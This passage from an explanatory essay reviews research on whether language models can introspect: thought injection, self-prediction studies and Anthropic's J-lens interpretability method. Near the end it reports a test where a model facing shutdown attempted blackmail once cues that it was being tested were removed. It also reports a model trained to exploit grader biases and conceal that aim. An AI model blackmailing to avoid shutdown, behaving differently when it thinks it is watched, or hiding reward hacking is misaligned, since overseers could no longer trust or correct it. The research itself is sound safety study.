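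An omission from the reasoning also doesn't show that the model had no access to the cause. In the health questions where Astra's reasoning gave grounds that looked independent, its final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. The information was therefore available to the model even when its reasoning didn't mention it. But the opinion was also in the prompt, so anyone who had read the prompt could have cited it.

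## Testing whether a model has special access to its own states

To show privileged access, a model has to report something about its own states that can't be inferred from the prompt or the model's own text. Researchers have been trying to design such tests for several years and still disagree about whether any model has passed.

### What a model has to go on

A transformer doesn't receive its weights as input, and no position in the residual stream holds a list of them, so a model can't look up a weight any more than a person can look up the strength of a synapse. It can get information about what its weights do only by running them on some input. This could still help it answer questions about its own behavior. If someone asks how the model would complete a sentence, its earlier layers might compute the completion, and its later layers might then extract what the person asked about it.

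Activations are easier to access because later layers read them from the residual stream. The program also stores each attention head's keys and values, so the head can reuse them at every later position. A model could therefore report a state that left no trace in the text. But inside the network, information only moves up through the layers. If a state first appears in layer 40 of a 60-layer network, only the last 20 layers can detect it and put it into words.

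The model also receives its own text as input. If it has mentioned the sea in every sentence, it can infer that something is making it think of the sea, but so can anyone else who reads the text.

Training also teaches a model facts about itself. A model can describe itself as a transformer because it learned this from its developer's documents, without examining anything when asked. The source of its knowledge about its own habits can be less obvious. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code could describe their code as insecure.

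### Four requirements for introspection

Researchers disagree about the results partly because they define introspection differently. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four requirements. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The influence must run inside the network and not through text the model has already written. Last, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state before it says so, which researchers call second-order or metacognitive representation. A report can meet some of these requirements and fail another:

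| Report | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku explains that it carried the one | Accuracy |
| A model says it is a transformer because training taught it to | Causal grounding |
| A model notices the sea in all its sentences and says it is obsessed with the sea | An internal route |
| Researchers stimulate the word "love", and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love" | Second-order representation |

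Other definitions require less. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a report introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that an outsider could often report the state just as accurately. They require introspection to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation.

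Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even this isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense, which also needs second-order representation. Every layer of a transformer computes with earlier states, including when a model judges the sentiment of a review, but nobody calls that introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could be accurate and could use information that no outsider has, yet it needn't represent the activations as its own state. Its reports could match those of a genuine self-monitor, so accuracy can't distinguish the two.

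People don't always meet these standards either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with general theories of why people do things, and that observers who know only the situation tend to give the same explanations. Haiku's account of addition is very similar to this kind of explanation.

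Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people know the processes that lead to their choices, but didn't deny that people know private facts, such as what they are paying attention to. A language model might likewise be able to report a state but not how that state led to its answer. Most experiments so far have tested only reports of states or dispositions.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can predict the first model's behaviour. For example, they asked a model to predict the second character of its own continuation of "Early in 1931, the". In a separate conversation, the model continued the text with "Kingdom of Nejd", so the right prediction was "i". They didn't let the models reason in writing before predicting.

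Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always gave the most common answer. After 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's average accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. The researchers then trained Llama 70B to predict its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable. A model's predictions about itself also remained accurate after further training changed its behaviour. But the models struggled with predictions about longer outputs, such as stories.

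A simple explanation is that Llama runs through its answer internally and reads off the second character. GPT-4o can't do this, because it would run through its own answer instead. This gives Llama an advantage over an outsider, but as Singh and colleagues point out, it doesn't require Llama to represent its own state, since the answer is enough.

The advantage might also come from differences between the two models. If Llama and GPT-4o have learned to organise text differently, Llama may find it easier to predict any model that resembles Llama, including itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by comparing models that were nearly identical. They used pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is

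log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sentence. For the other measure, they asked which sentence was better English and compared the model's probabilities for answering "1" and "2", averaging over both orders of the sentences.

If a model can consult its own preferences, its answers about which sentence is grammatical should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers training started from. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. Their main analysis used 294 pairs of sentences, excluding pairs that almost every model judged alike. Models that were more alike predicted each other better, but a model had no additional advantage in predicting itself. A model's answers and probabilities often favored different sentences,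 although both favored the grammatical one more often than chance. The models therefore understood the question but seem to have answered it using different knowledge from what they use to predict text.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because only Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task. The tasks also differ in difficulty. A model can work out the start of a short answer in one pass, but the probability of a sentence is the product of probabilities from every position, and the model may never compute that product. If no internal state contains it, failing to report it wouldn't show that the model can't report the states it does have.

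### The dispute over temperature

After a model scores every possible next token, the program that runs it divides the scores by a number called the temperature, then turns them into probabilities. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and 1.6 times as likely at 2. Higher temperatures therefore produce more surprising text.

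Comsa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence and then estimate whether its temperature was high or low. It was sometimes right. They regarded this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the estimate. In one high-temperature reply, the model guessed correctly and cited its "somewhat whimsical opening clause" as evidence.

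However, any reader can notice whimsical wording, so a model doesn't need special access to its own states to do so. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* reports that when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, models often said their temperature was high even when it was low. When the prompt asked for a factual sentence, they generally said their temperature was low, according to the summary in Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), *In-Context Neurofeedback*. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature as well as the model that wrote the sentence.

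We would expect this result if the models judged only by style. The temperature is applied after the network finishes its calculation, so the network never receives it as input. A model could still have an advantage over an outsider by comparing the words in its text with its stored predictions for those positions. If many of the words were unlikely under those predictions, the temperature was probably high. The models in the study apparently didn't make this comparison, or didn't make it well enough to help.

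### Planting a thought

To create a state that the prompt doesn't reveal, Lindsey altered the activations of Claude models directly. To find a direction for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added the direction to the residual stream while the model read the end of the prompt and wrote its reply.

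A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent and reported an injected thought before correctly naming the concept. The order matters because once the model has written "dust", it could infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. When nothing was injected, neither it nor any other commercial Claude model in the study reported a thought in 100 trials. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, which is well below the 20 per cent success rate.

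Two further tests make simple explanations less likely. In the first, injections didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a general bias towards yes. In the second, a variant of the prompt let the model name any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without saying yes. It still detected 18 per cent of injections in 50 trials, which is evidence against the explanation that it said yes only to bring up the concept.

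In one failed trial, "ocean" was injected and the model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Stronger injections could make it lose track of the question or write nonsense. The explanation in the prompt seems to have helped a great deal. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only two of 50 replies hinted at the right concept.

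Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, but among the other models, the more capable ones didn't generally do better. Models that had only learned to predict text raised many false alarms and did no better on real injections than their false-alarm rate would predict. Further training therefore seems to matter, as does the kind of training. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better in several cases, though some of these also raised many false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a tension between the mechanisms for introspection and those for refusal, so a model may deny states that its activations would allow it to report.

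Another experiment tested whether models consult stored states without being asked to introspect. Lindsey gave the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and put an arbitrary word such as "bread" into its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey injected "bread" into the model's activations at the earlier sentence, it often said the word was intentional and made up a reason. Injecting "bread" after the reply didn't have this effect.

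The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier state, which an outsider with only the text couldn't do. Its answer was also false, because it hadn't chosen the word and the association it offered as a reason didn't exist. A report can therefore depend on an internal state and still be a confabulation.

### When the prompt does the suggesting

Singh and colleagues argue that two kinds of positive result have simpler explanations. In the first, researchers choose a direction in a model's activations and label each sentence by where the activations it produces fall along that direction. They show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Ji-An and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could do this, which seemed to show that they could monitor their own activations along the direction.

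But the labels may also be predictable from the sentences alone. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, and these predicted one set of labels at least as well as the models did. The other labels came from a probe for whether an action was unethical, which a model can judge from the sentence. When the researchers trained the probe on shuffled labels, its direction no longer had an ethical meaning, and the models' accuracy fell close to that of always choosing the more common label.

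They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models had to predict how strongly their activations favoured a fact they knew over a false claim in the prompt. A classifier predicted these strengths slightly better than Llama 3-70B did, even though it received only the embeddings of words such as "France" and "Rome", not the claim itself.

These controls show that the tasks don't require privileged access, but the models may still have it. A model might be able to monitor directions it uses, such as those for ethics or sentiment, and still fail on an arbitrary direction that has no function in its processing.

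Lindsey's experiment avoids this weakness because the injected concept isn't in the prompt. But the model may only be noticing that something is odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". They left the activations alone but began the prompt with lines such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi". If a model specifically detects changes to its activations, it shouldn't report an injection here. The table shows the share of trials in which three open models reported an injection when the only other answer was that nothing had happened.

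| Model | Nothing changed | Suggestive prompt | Real injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 48.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 3.8% | 0% |

Gemma reported injections far more often after a suggestive prompt than after a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's original pattern most clearly, but they also often reported injections when given only a suggestive prompt. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything, so its results neither support nor undermine the original finding.

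The prompt may not have allowed the right answer. A model that has just read twenty lines about sushi, and can choose only between "a thought was injected" and "nothing happened", might reasonably choose the first. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. No model reliably distinguished injected thoughts from manipulated prompts.

With one wording of the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B reported an injection in 40 per cent of trials with a real injection, 17 per cent of those with a suggestive prompt and 12 per cent of those with neither. Its answers therefore carried some information about what had happened. But the model could produce the same pattern by detecting a disturbance without identifying its cause, if injections disturbed the network more than the prompts did. In trials with a real injection, it attributed the effect to the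 prompt almost as often as to an injection, at 38 per cent.

Singh and colleagues searched for the layer at which each model detected injections best. For Llama-3.1-70B this was layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's best results came from much deeper layers. The difference might matter because a change as early as layer 2 may be hard to distinguish from a change to the input. Nobody outside Anthropic can alter the activations of the Claude models Lindsey tested, so outsiders can't check whether those models also confuse prompts with injections.

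### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that large open models could often detect that a concept had been injected but not which one. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". They needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept, and their wrong guesses came earlier than their right ones. This suggests that detecting an injection and identifying it are separate processes.

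Some of Lindsey's results point the same way. Random directions with no known meaning could also make Opus 4.1 report a thought, but only when they were much stronger, and then in nine of 100 trials. The words it named showed no obvious pattern. "Apple" was one of the two most common answers when a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals raised false alarms.

Opus 4.1 identified the concept in each of its successes, but this is less surprising than its detecting an injected thought at all. Adding a concept's direction makes a model more likely to write about that concept, so once the model has said that it detects a thought, the injection itself may supply the right word. Lindsey agrees that the detection is what needs explaining, and suggests that a circuit may detect when activations are unusual for their context.

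Training can make detection much more reliable. According to Singh and colleagues, Rivera and Africa trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model to detect steering, and it then caught 95.5 per cent of injections with no false alarms. Such a monitor could be useful, but its success doesn't show whether the original model could detect steering, since training may have created that ability. The same question arises about models trained to explain their own activations.

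### Looking for a shared cause

If a model's report depends on the process it describes, the two should share a cause inside the network. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for such a cause in models that had learned preferences nobody had stated to them.

The researchers invented 100 characters, such as a Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Each character had five random weights for attributes such as noise and price. An option's score was the sum of its attribute values, each rescaled to between 0 and 1 and multiplied by the character's weight for that attribute. The models learned only from examples of which option a character would choose. The researchers then asked them, in separate conversations, to state the weights they had used. The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense because they were random, and they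 couldn't infer them from earlier choices because the new conversations didn't contain any.

In an earlier version of this experiment, Plunkett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between the weights GPT-4o reported and the weights behind its choices. Singh and colleagues consider that study the most carefully controlled positive result so far, but note that training might have stored a separate description of the preferences. If so, the model could report that description without using the preferences that guided its choices.

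Atkinson and colleagues compared two stages in the training of a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model. After 1,000 steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report its preferences. The preferences had also moved five or six layers earlier in the network, where the mechanisms that produce reports may be better able to use them. In a smaller model that couldn't report its preferences, confining the training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much more accurate. Both findings fit the fact that information can only move from earlier layers to later ones.

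They then estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. If the same parts matter for both, the two lists should be similar. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that didn't. Keeping only the parts that mattered most for one task also preserved more of the ability to do the other in the accurate models than in the others. This is evidence against a separately stored description. Researchers can use this method without understanding or believing the reports.

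We can't yet use the scores to judge whether an individual model's reports are reliable, because the scores of the accurate and inaccurate models overlapped. All the accurate models in this comparison also came from a later stage of training than the inaccurate ones, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect the amount of training. The reports also concern stable preferences with a simple form, so they reveal little about whether a model can report the steps behind a single answer.

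### Changing a state without changing the text

A model might also show that it has access to a state by controlling it. Lindsey found that Claude models represented aquariums more strongly while copying out an unrelated sentence when the prompt also told them to think about aquariums. But the prompt named the concept, so the models didn't have to discover anything about their activations. Ji-An and colleagues had also reported that models could control their activations, but labelled examples showed the models what kind of sentence to produce.

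*In-Context Neurofeedback* removes these clues. The method comes from experiments in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score, without knowing what it measures. Aoki and colleagues told open models to maximise a score while writing the same sentence in every turn. A probe converted the model's activations into a number between 0 and 100, for example according to how positive they were. The model saw only this number. Other sessions reversed the score, so that a probe reading of 70 earned 30 points, or gave random scores.

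After 50 turns, the activations should have been more positive in the sessions that rewarded positivity than in those that rewarded the opposite. The researchers tested this with both the probe's readings and the models' own judgements of the sentence, across four models, three subjects and five layers, for a total of 120 comparisons. The expected difference was statistically significant in 45 of them, but always small. The researchers plotted the changes over time for sentiment in the middle layer, where positivity rose in all the sessions, even those with random scores.

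Even the small differences needn't reflect deliberate control. A high score resembles praise, and a run of high scores might make the activations more positive without the model working out what produces them. But the task is much harder than reporting a state, because the model has to discover an unnamed direction from a single number and then move along it. Aoki and colleagues accept that failing the task doesn't rule out deliberate control.

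### Where the two sides agree

Lindsey and the critics disagree less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Lindsey says the ability is highly unreliable and usually fails, and accepts that a model may invent much of what it adds about the experience of having a thought injected. Lindsey also acknowledges that the experiments don't directly demonstrate second-order representation, and thinks several narrow circuits could explain all the results. Singh and colleagues accept that injection gives a model information that isn't in the prompt, and they don't conclude that models lack introspection.

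The remaining dispute is largely about whether a model introspects if it merely detects that its state is unusual. Lindsey's definition can count this as introspection, because a model may recognise only one property of a thought, such as its being out of place. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own processing. For someone who wants to rely on a model's reports, what those reports can distinguish matters more. If a model also reported an unusual state when a user talked too much about one subject, such as sushi, its reports would be a poor way to find out whether somebody had tampered with it.

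Both sides also think better evidence will have to come from inside the network. Singh and colleagues suggest that a representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to several kinds of abnormality, and that later parts of the network should use it, for instance to make the model more cautious. It should also be separable from simpler cues, such as the size of an activation. To test this, researchers can make activations large without injecting a concept, or inject a concept without making activations large, and see which change the representation responds to. Researchers with access to a model's weights can test such mechanisms directly, whereas psychologists have to infer them mostly from behaviour.

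## Altering the states a model can put into words

When Lindsey injected concepts into Claude's activations, the model sometimes named them, but the experiments didn't show which part of an activation such reports depend on. That part now seems to be small. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified directions that each correspond to a word the model is disposed to say. Changing them altered what Claude models reported and redirected their unwritten reasoning, but left many routine abilities intact.

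### Reading words from the middle of a network

Researchers can take the matrix that scores tokens after the last layer, W_U, and apply it to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. This is the logit lens:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the stream at one position in the chosen layer, norm is the network's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens give a rough idea of what the layer represents. But the method assumes that a middle layer uses the same direction for a word as the last layer. This is a reasonable approximation near the end of the network but a poor one earlier.

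The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the difference. A Jacobian is a matrix of how much each number in an output would change after a tiny change to each number in the input. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how tiny changes to the stream at position t of a given layer affect the last layer's stream at t and at every later position t′. They then averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which gave one matrix J per layer:

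J = average of ∂h_last(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The result is a ranked list of the words that an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers and the score for "spider" is the second number in the last layer. A middle layer stores the idea of a spider in the first number, so h = (1, 0). In half of all contexts, later layers add four times the first number to the second, and in the other half they add nothing. The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0, because the second number is still 0 in the middle layer. The J-lens gives it a score of 2 (ignoring the rescaling), because on average later layers add twice the first number to the second.

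An older alternative, the tuned lens, also applies a learned map at each layer, but researchers train it to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer without the intermediate steps. On one question, the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38 per cent of the way through the network. The logit lens also showed "Mars", but only in later layers.

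The J-lens assigns a direction to every token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so one could build any activation by combining enough of these directions, but only about 25 are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that combine a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. Any activation then splits into a J-space part, which is its closest match in the J-space, and a remainder. Beyond what random directions would explain, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations.

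The researchers number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. Before about layer 38 the J-lens mostly shows noise, and after about layer 92 it mostly shows the next token. Most of the experiments concern Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers between these two points.

### Swapping what the model reports

In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens, and the model answered "Soccer". They ran the prompt again and swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" in the activation by measuring how much of each word's direction it contained and exchanging the two amounts. They left everything else unchanged. This time the model named rugby.

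This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so a direction that disposes a model to say "Rugby" should do so here too. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the model's information about an item would have worked as well. They obtained concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 per cent of a vector's variance, but swapping it still put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder and 88 per cent for the plain J-lens directions.

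Even the remainder's small effect depended on the J-space. Later layers could have detected the concept in the remainder and written it back into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values, the effect disappeared.

The researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6.5 per cent of a vector's variance is naturally about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so the rescaling enlarged it relative to the remainder. The result shows that reports are much more sensitive to J-space directions than to the remainder, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes in an ordinary run.

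A variant of the injection experiment gave similar results. The researchers added a J-lens direction, such as "lightning", while the model was reading the user's message. They began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, and in most trials the model completed it with the injected word. It didn't say the word earlier in the reply, so the injection hadn't simply made the word more likely throughout. But because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the result is evidence about how a model identifies an injected concept, not about whether it can detect the interference.

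Models can also bring concepts into the J-space on request. Researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out a sentence about a painting. The J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although the model wrote nothing about arithmetic. Such instructions apparently change little outside the J-space. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the J-lens. A separate probe for Python code, from which they had removed the J-space part, hardly responded, though it did respond to real Python code.

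### The unspoken step between question and answer

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

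They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, replacing each middle step with a random one of the same kind. The answer changed to match the replacement 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the numbers directly, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to get the answer. If the animal swap had worked only because the direction for "ant" happened to contain some of the direction for "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

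To check whether the J-space mattered more than other representations of the same step, the researchers built probes for the middle steps without using the J-lens. For example, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China and subtracted the average for all the countries and other middle steps. The J-space part of a probe typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of its variance. Over 90 prompts, swapping that part changed the answer as intended 61 per cent of the time, about as often as swapping the plain J-lens directions (60 per cent). Swapping the rest of the probe did so 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

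So the remainder can influence the answer, but seems to do so mostly by changing the J-space first. This is better evidence that the J-space plays a part in reasoning than the sport experiment was, because here the model never had to say the word the researchers swapped.

Planning works in a similar way. The model completed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". At the start of the second line, the J-lens already showed "fight". Replacing it with "light" made the line end in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model had used the planned word to choose it.

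A model can also use one representation for several purposes. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing France with China in the same way each time changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. But across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded at normal strength, and 101 at double strength. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases, while number-word swaps never worked at normal strength. Number words appeared only weakly in the J-lens even before the swaps. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the words.

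### Writing Spanish while reporting French

A model can use a piece of information without using the J-space representation of it. In the clearest example, researchers gave a model passages in Spanish that never mention the language, with several tasks that depend on knowing which language the passage is in. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's J-space while it read the question.

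| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through (a French sentence had been added) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the first three kinds of answer nearly always changed to match the swap, while the last two hardly changed. The model therefore represented the language in more than one way. It used the J-space to name the language or answer an unfamiliar question about it, but not to write in that language.

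"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, including those the swap didn't affect. So a word's appearance in the J-lens doesn't by itself show that the model is using it for the task.

In another experiment, the J-space representation appeared only when the task required it. A model continuing a text with a fixed line width has to track how many characters it has written so it can break the line in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model such passages and looked for numbers in the J-lens. They found almost none while the model simply continued the text. A swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties didn't move the line break.

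When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-lens and it answered "46". The same swap changed the answer to "65". When the model was asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from F (for forty-six) to S (for sixty-five). The model represented the count throughout, but brought it into the J-space only when it had to report the count or do something unusual with it.

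Depth also affects what a J-space representation does. The researchers described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the representation of "France" from layers 38 to 54 left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing it from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in either case. The earlier representation apparently helps the model avoid saying a word, and the later one helps it say the word.

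### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed the J-space's main contents by deleting the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, because deleting those might simply have stopped the model from writing its answer.

Altering these states across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. The model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, on judging the sentiment or grammar of a text, and on finding answers in a passage. Its scores for analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

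The intervention affected the model's answers to maths word problems much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, it apparently no longer has to keep that result in the J-space.

It is harder to say what the impaired tasks have in common. Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-space as necessary for "flexible" tasks but not for "automatic" ones. They suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, but that would make their claim about automatic tasks true by definition. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, yet scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, also fell below those of Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space.

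### Judgements that stay unspoken

A model can have a word in its J-space and never write it. In one test, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply so that it chose an option the model had previously rejected. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-lens, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model defended the option without mentioning an objection.

The researchers also used the J-lens on a scenario in which the model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. The unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but it did so in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario". The share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent.

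This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it suspected a test, but Neel Nanda raises another possible explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write the words, and what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next, so the intervention may have worked partly by changing the written reasoning.

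Nanda was more impressed by results from a model trained to exploit biases in the system that graded it, and to conceal this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens at the start of its replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the J-lens for a comparison model without the hidden aim, or in the logit lens for the trained model. Nanda warns that this kind of training may keep the subject of the training active in the model all the time, which would make such aims easier to find than in an ordinary model.

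If a model reasons with words it is disposed to say, then teaching it to say different things should change its silent reasoning too. To test this, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to state relevant ethical principles when interrupted mid-task and asked to reflect, then tested it without interruptions. On one test, where the model had to summarise work that included a fabricated software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but didn't change the score of the model without this training. On a second test, a similar removal undid only part of the improvement. Nanda liked the method but thought other theories of how models work could have inspired it equally well.

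### Concepts without a word of their own

The J-lens can only identify concepts that have a single token. "Blackmail" isn't one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens showed the fragment "black". The lens also doesn't show how the model relates the words it lists, which might include "spider", "legs" and "eight". Some readouts make no sense to people, and the researchers don't know whether these are noise or unfamiliar concepts.

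To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 words. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each word without using it, and averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. They then subtracted the average for other words and corrected for the directions in which activations vary most. They used the resulting vectors to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" in the model's activations during a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the answer changed from Russian to German. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, whereas the J-lens did much worse on the longer ones. However, the template lens sometimes shows the answer instead of an intermediate step, as the tuned lens does.

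A further extension, the "oracle lens", produces whole phrases. One trained model generates phrases and another converts them into template vectors, which must add up to approximately the original activation. Just before the end of a faulty program, the lens produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug. On average, its phrases explained 31 per cent of the variance, after an adjustment that evens out the different directions. The phrases are more informative than a list of tokens, but producing them takes far more computation and requires training two extra models.

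### What happened in another model

Nanda and two collaborators tried to reproduce the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They built the lens fairly easily, using only 25 prompts. Swapping a word had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The experiments with multiple languages and with misspelled words succeeded, and the attempt to make the model hold a concept in mind moderately succeeded. The experiments with poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the model's weaker abilities.

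The most awkward result came from the two-step questions, where swapping the answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the middle step. This fits a simpler explanation, which Nanda illustrates with a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and get Paris, without first identifying France. Swapping "France" could then work only because its direction resembles that of "Paris".

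For Claude, the difference in depth between the two swaps counts against this explanation, and Nanda finds that evidence convincing. In Qwen, the questions may have been too easy to require two separate steps. Still, the replication supports the J-lens as a way to read concepts much more strongly than it supports the claim that silent reasoning depends on the J-space in all large models.

Nanda also suggests why words a model might say should be useful for finding its intermediate steps. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" immediately, before there is any sign that the fact will be needed. Many later parts of the network may use this fact, so it helps if they can all read it from the same direction. One possible use is to output the word "basketball", which links the direction to that word. On this account, a concept that only one part of the network uses may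 have no such shared direction, and the J-lens could miss it.

### One workspace or many accessible states?

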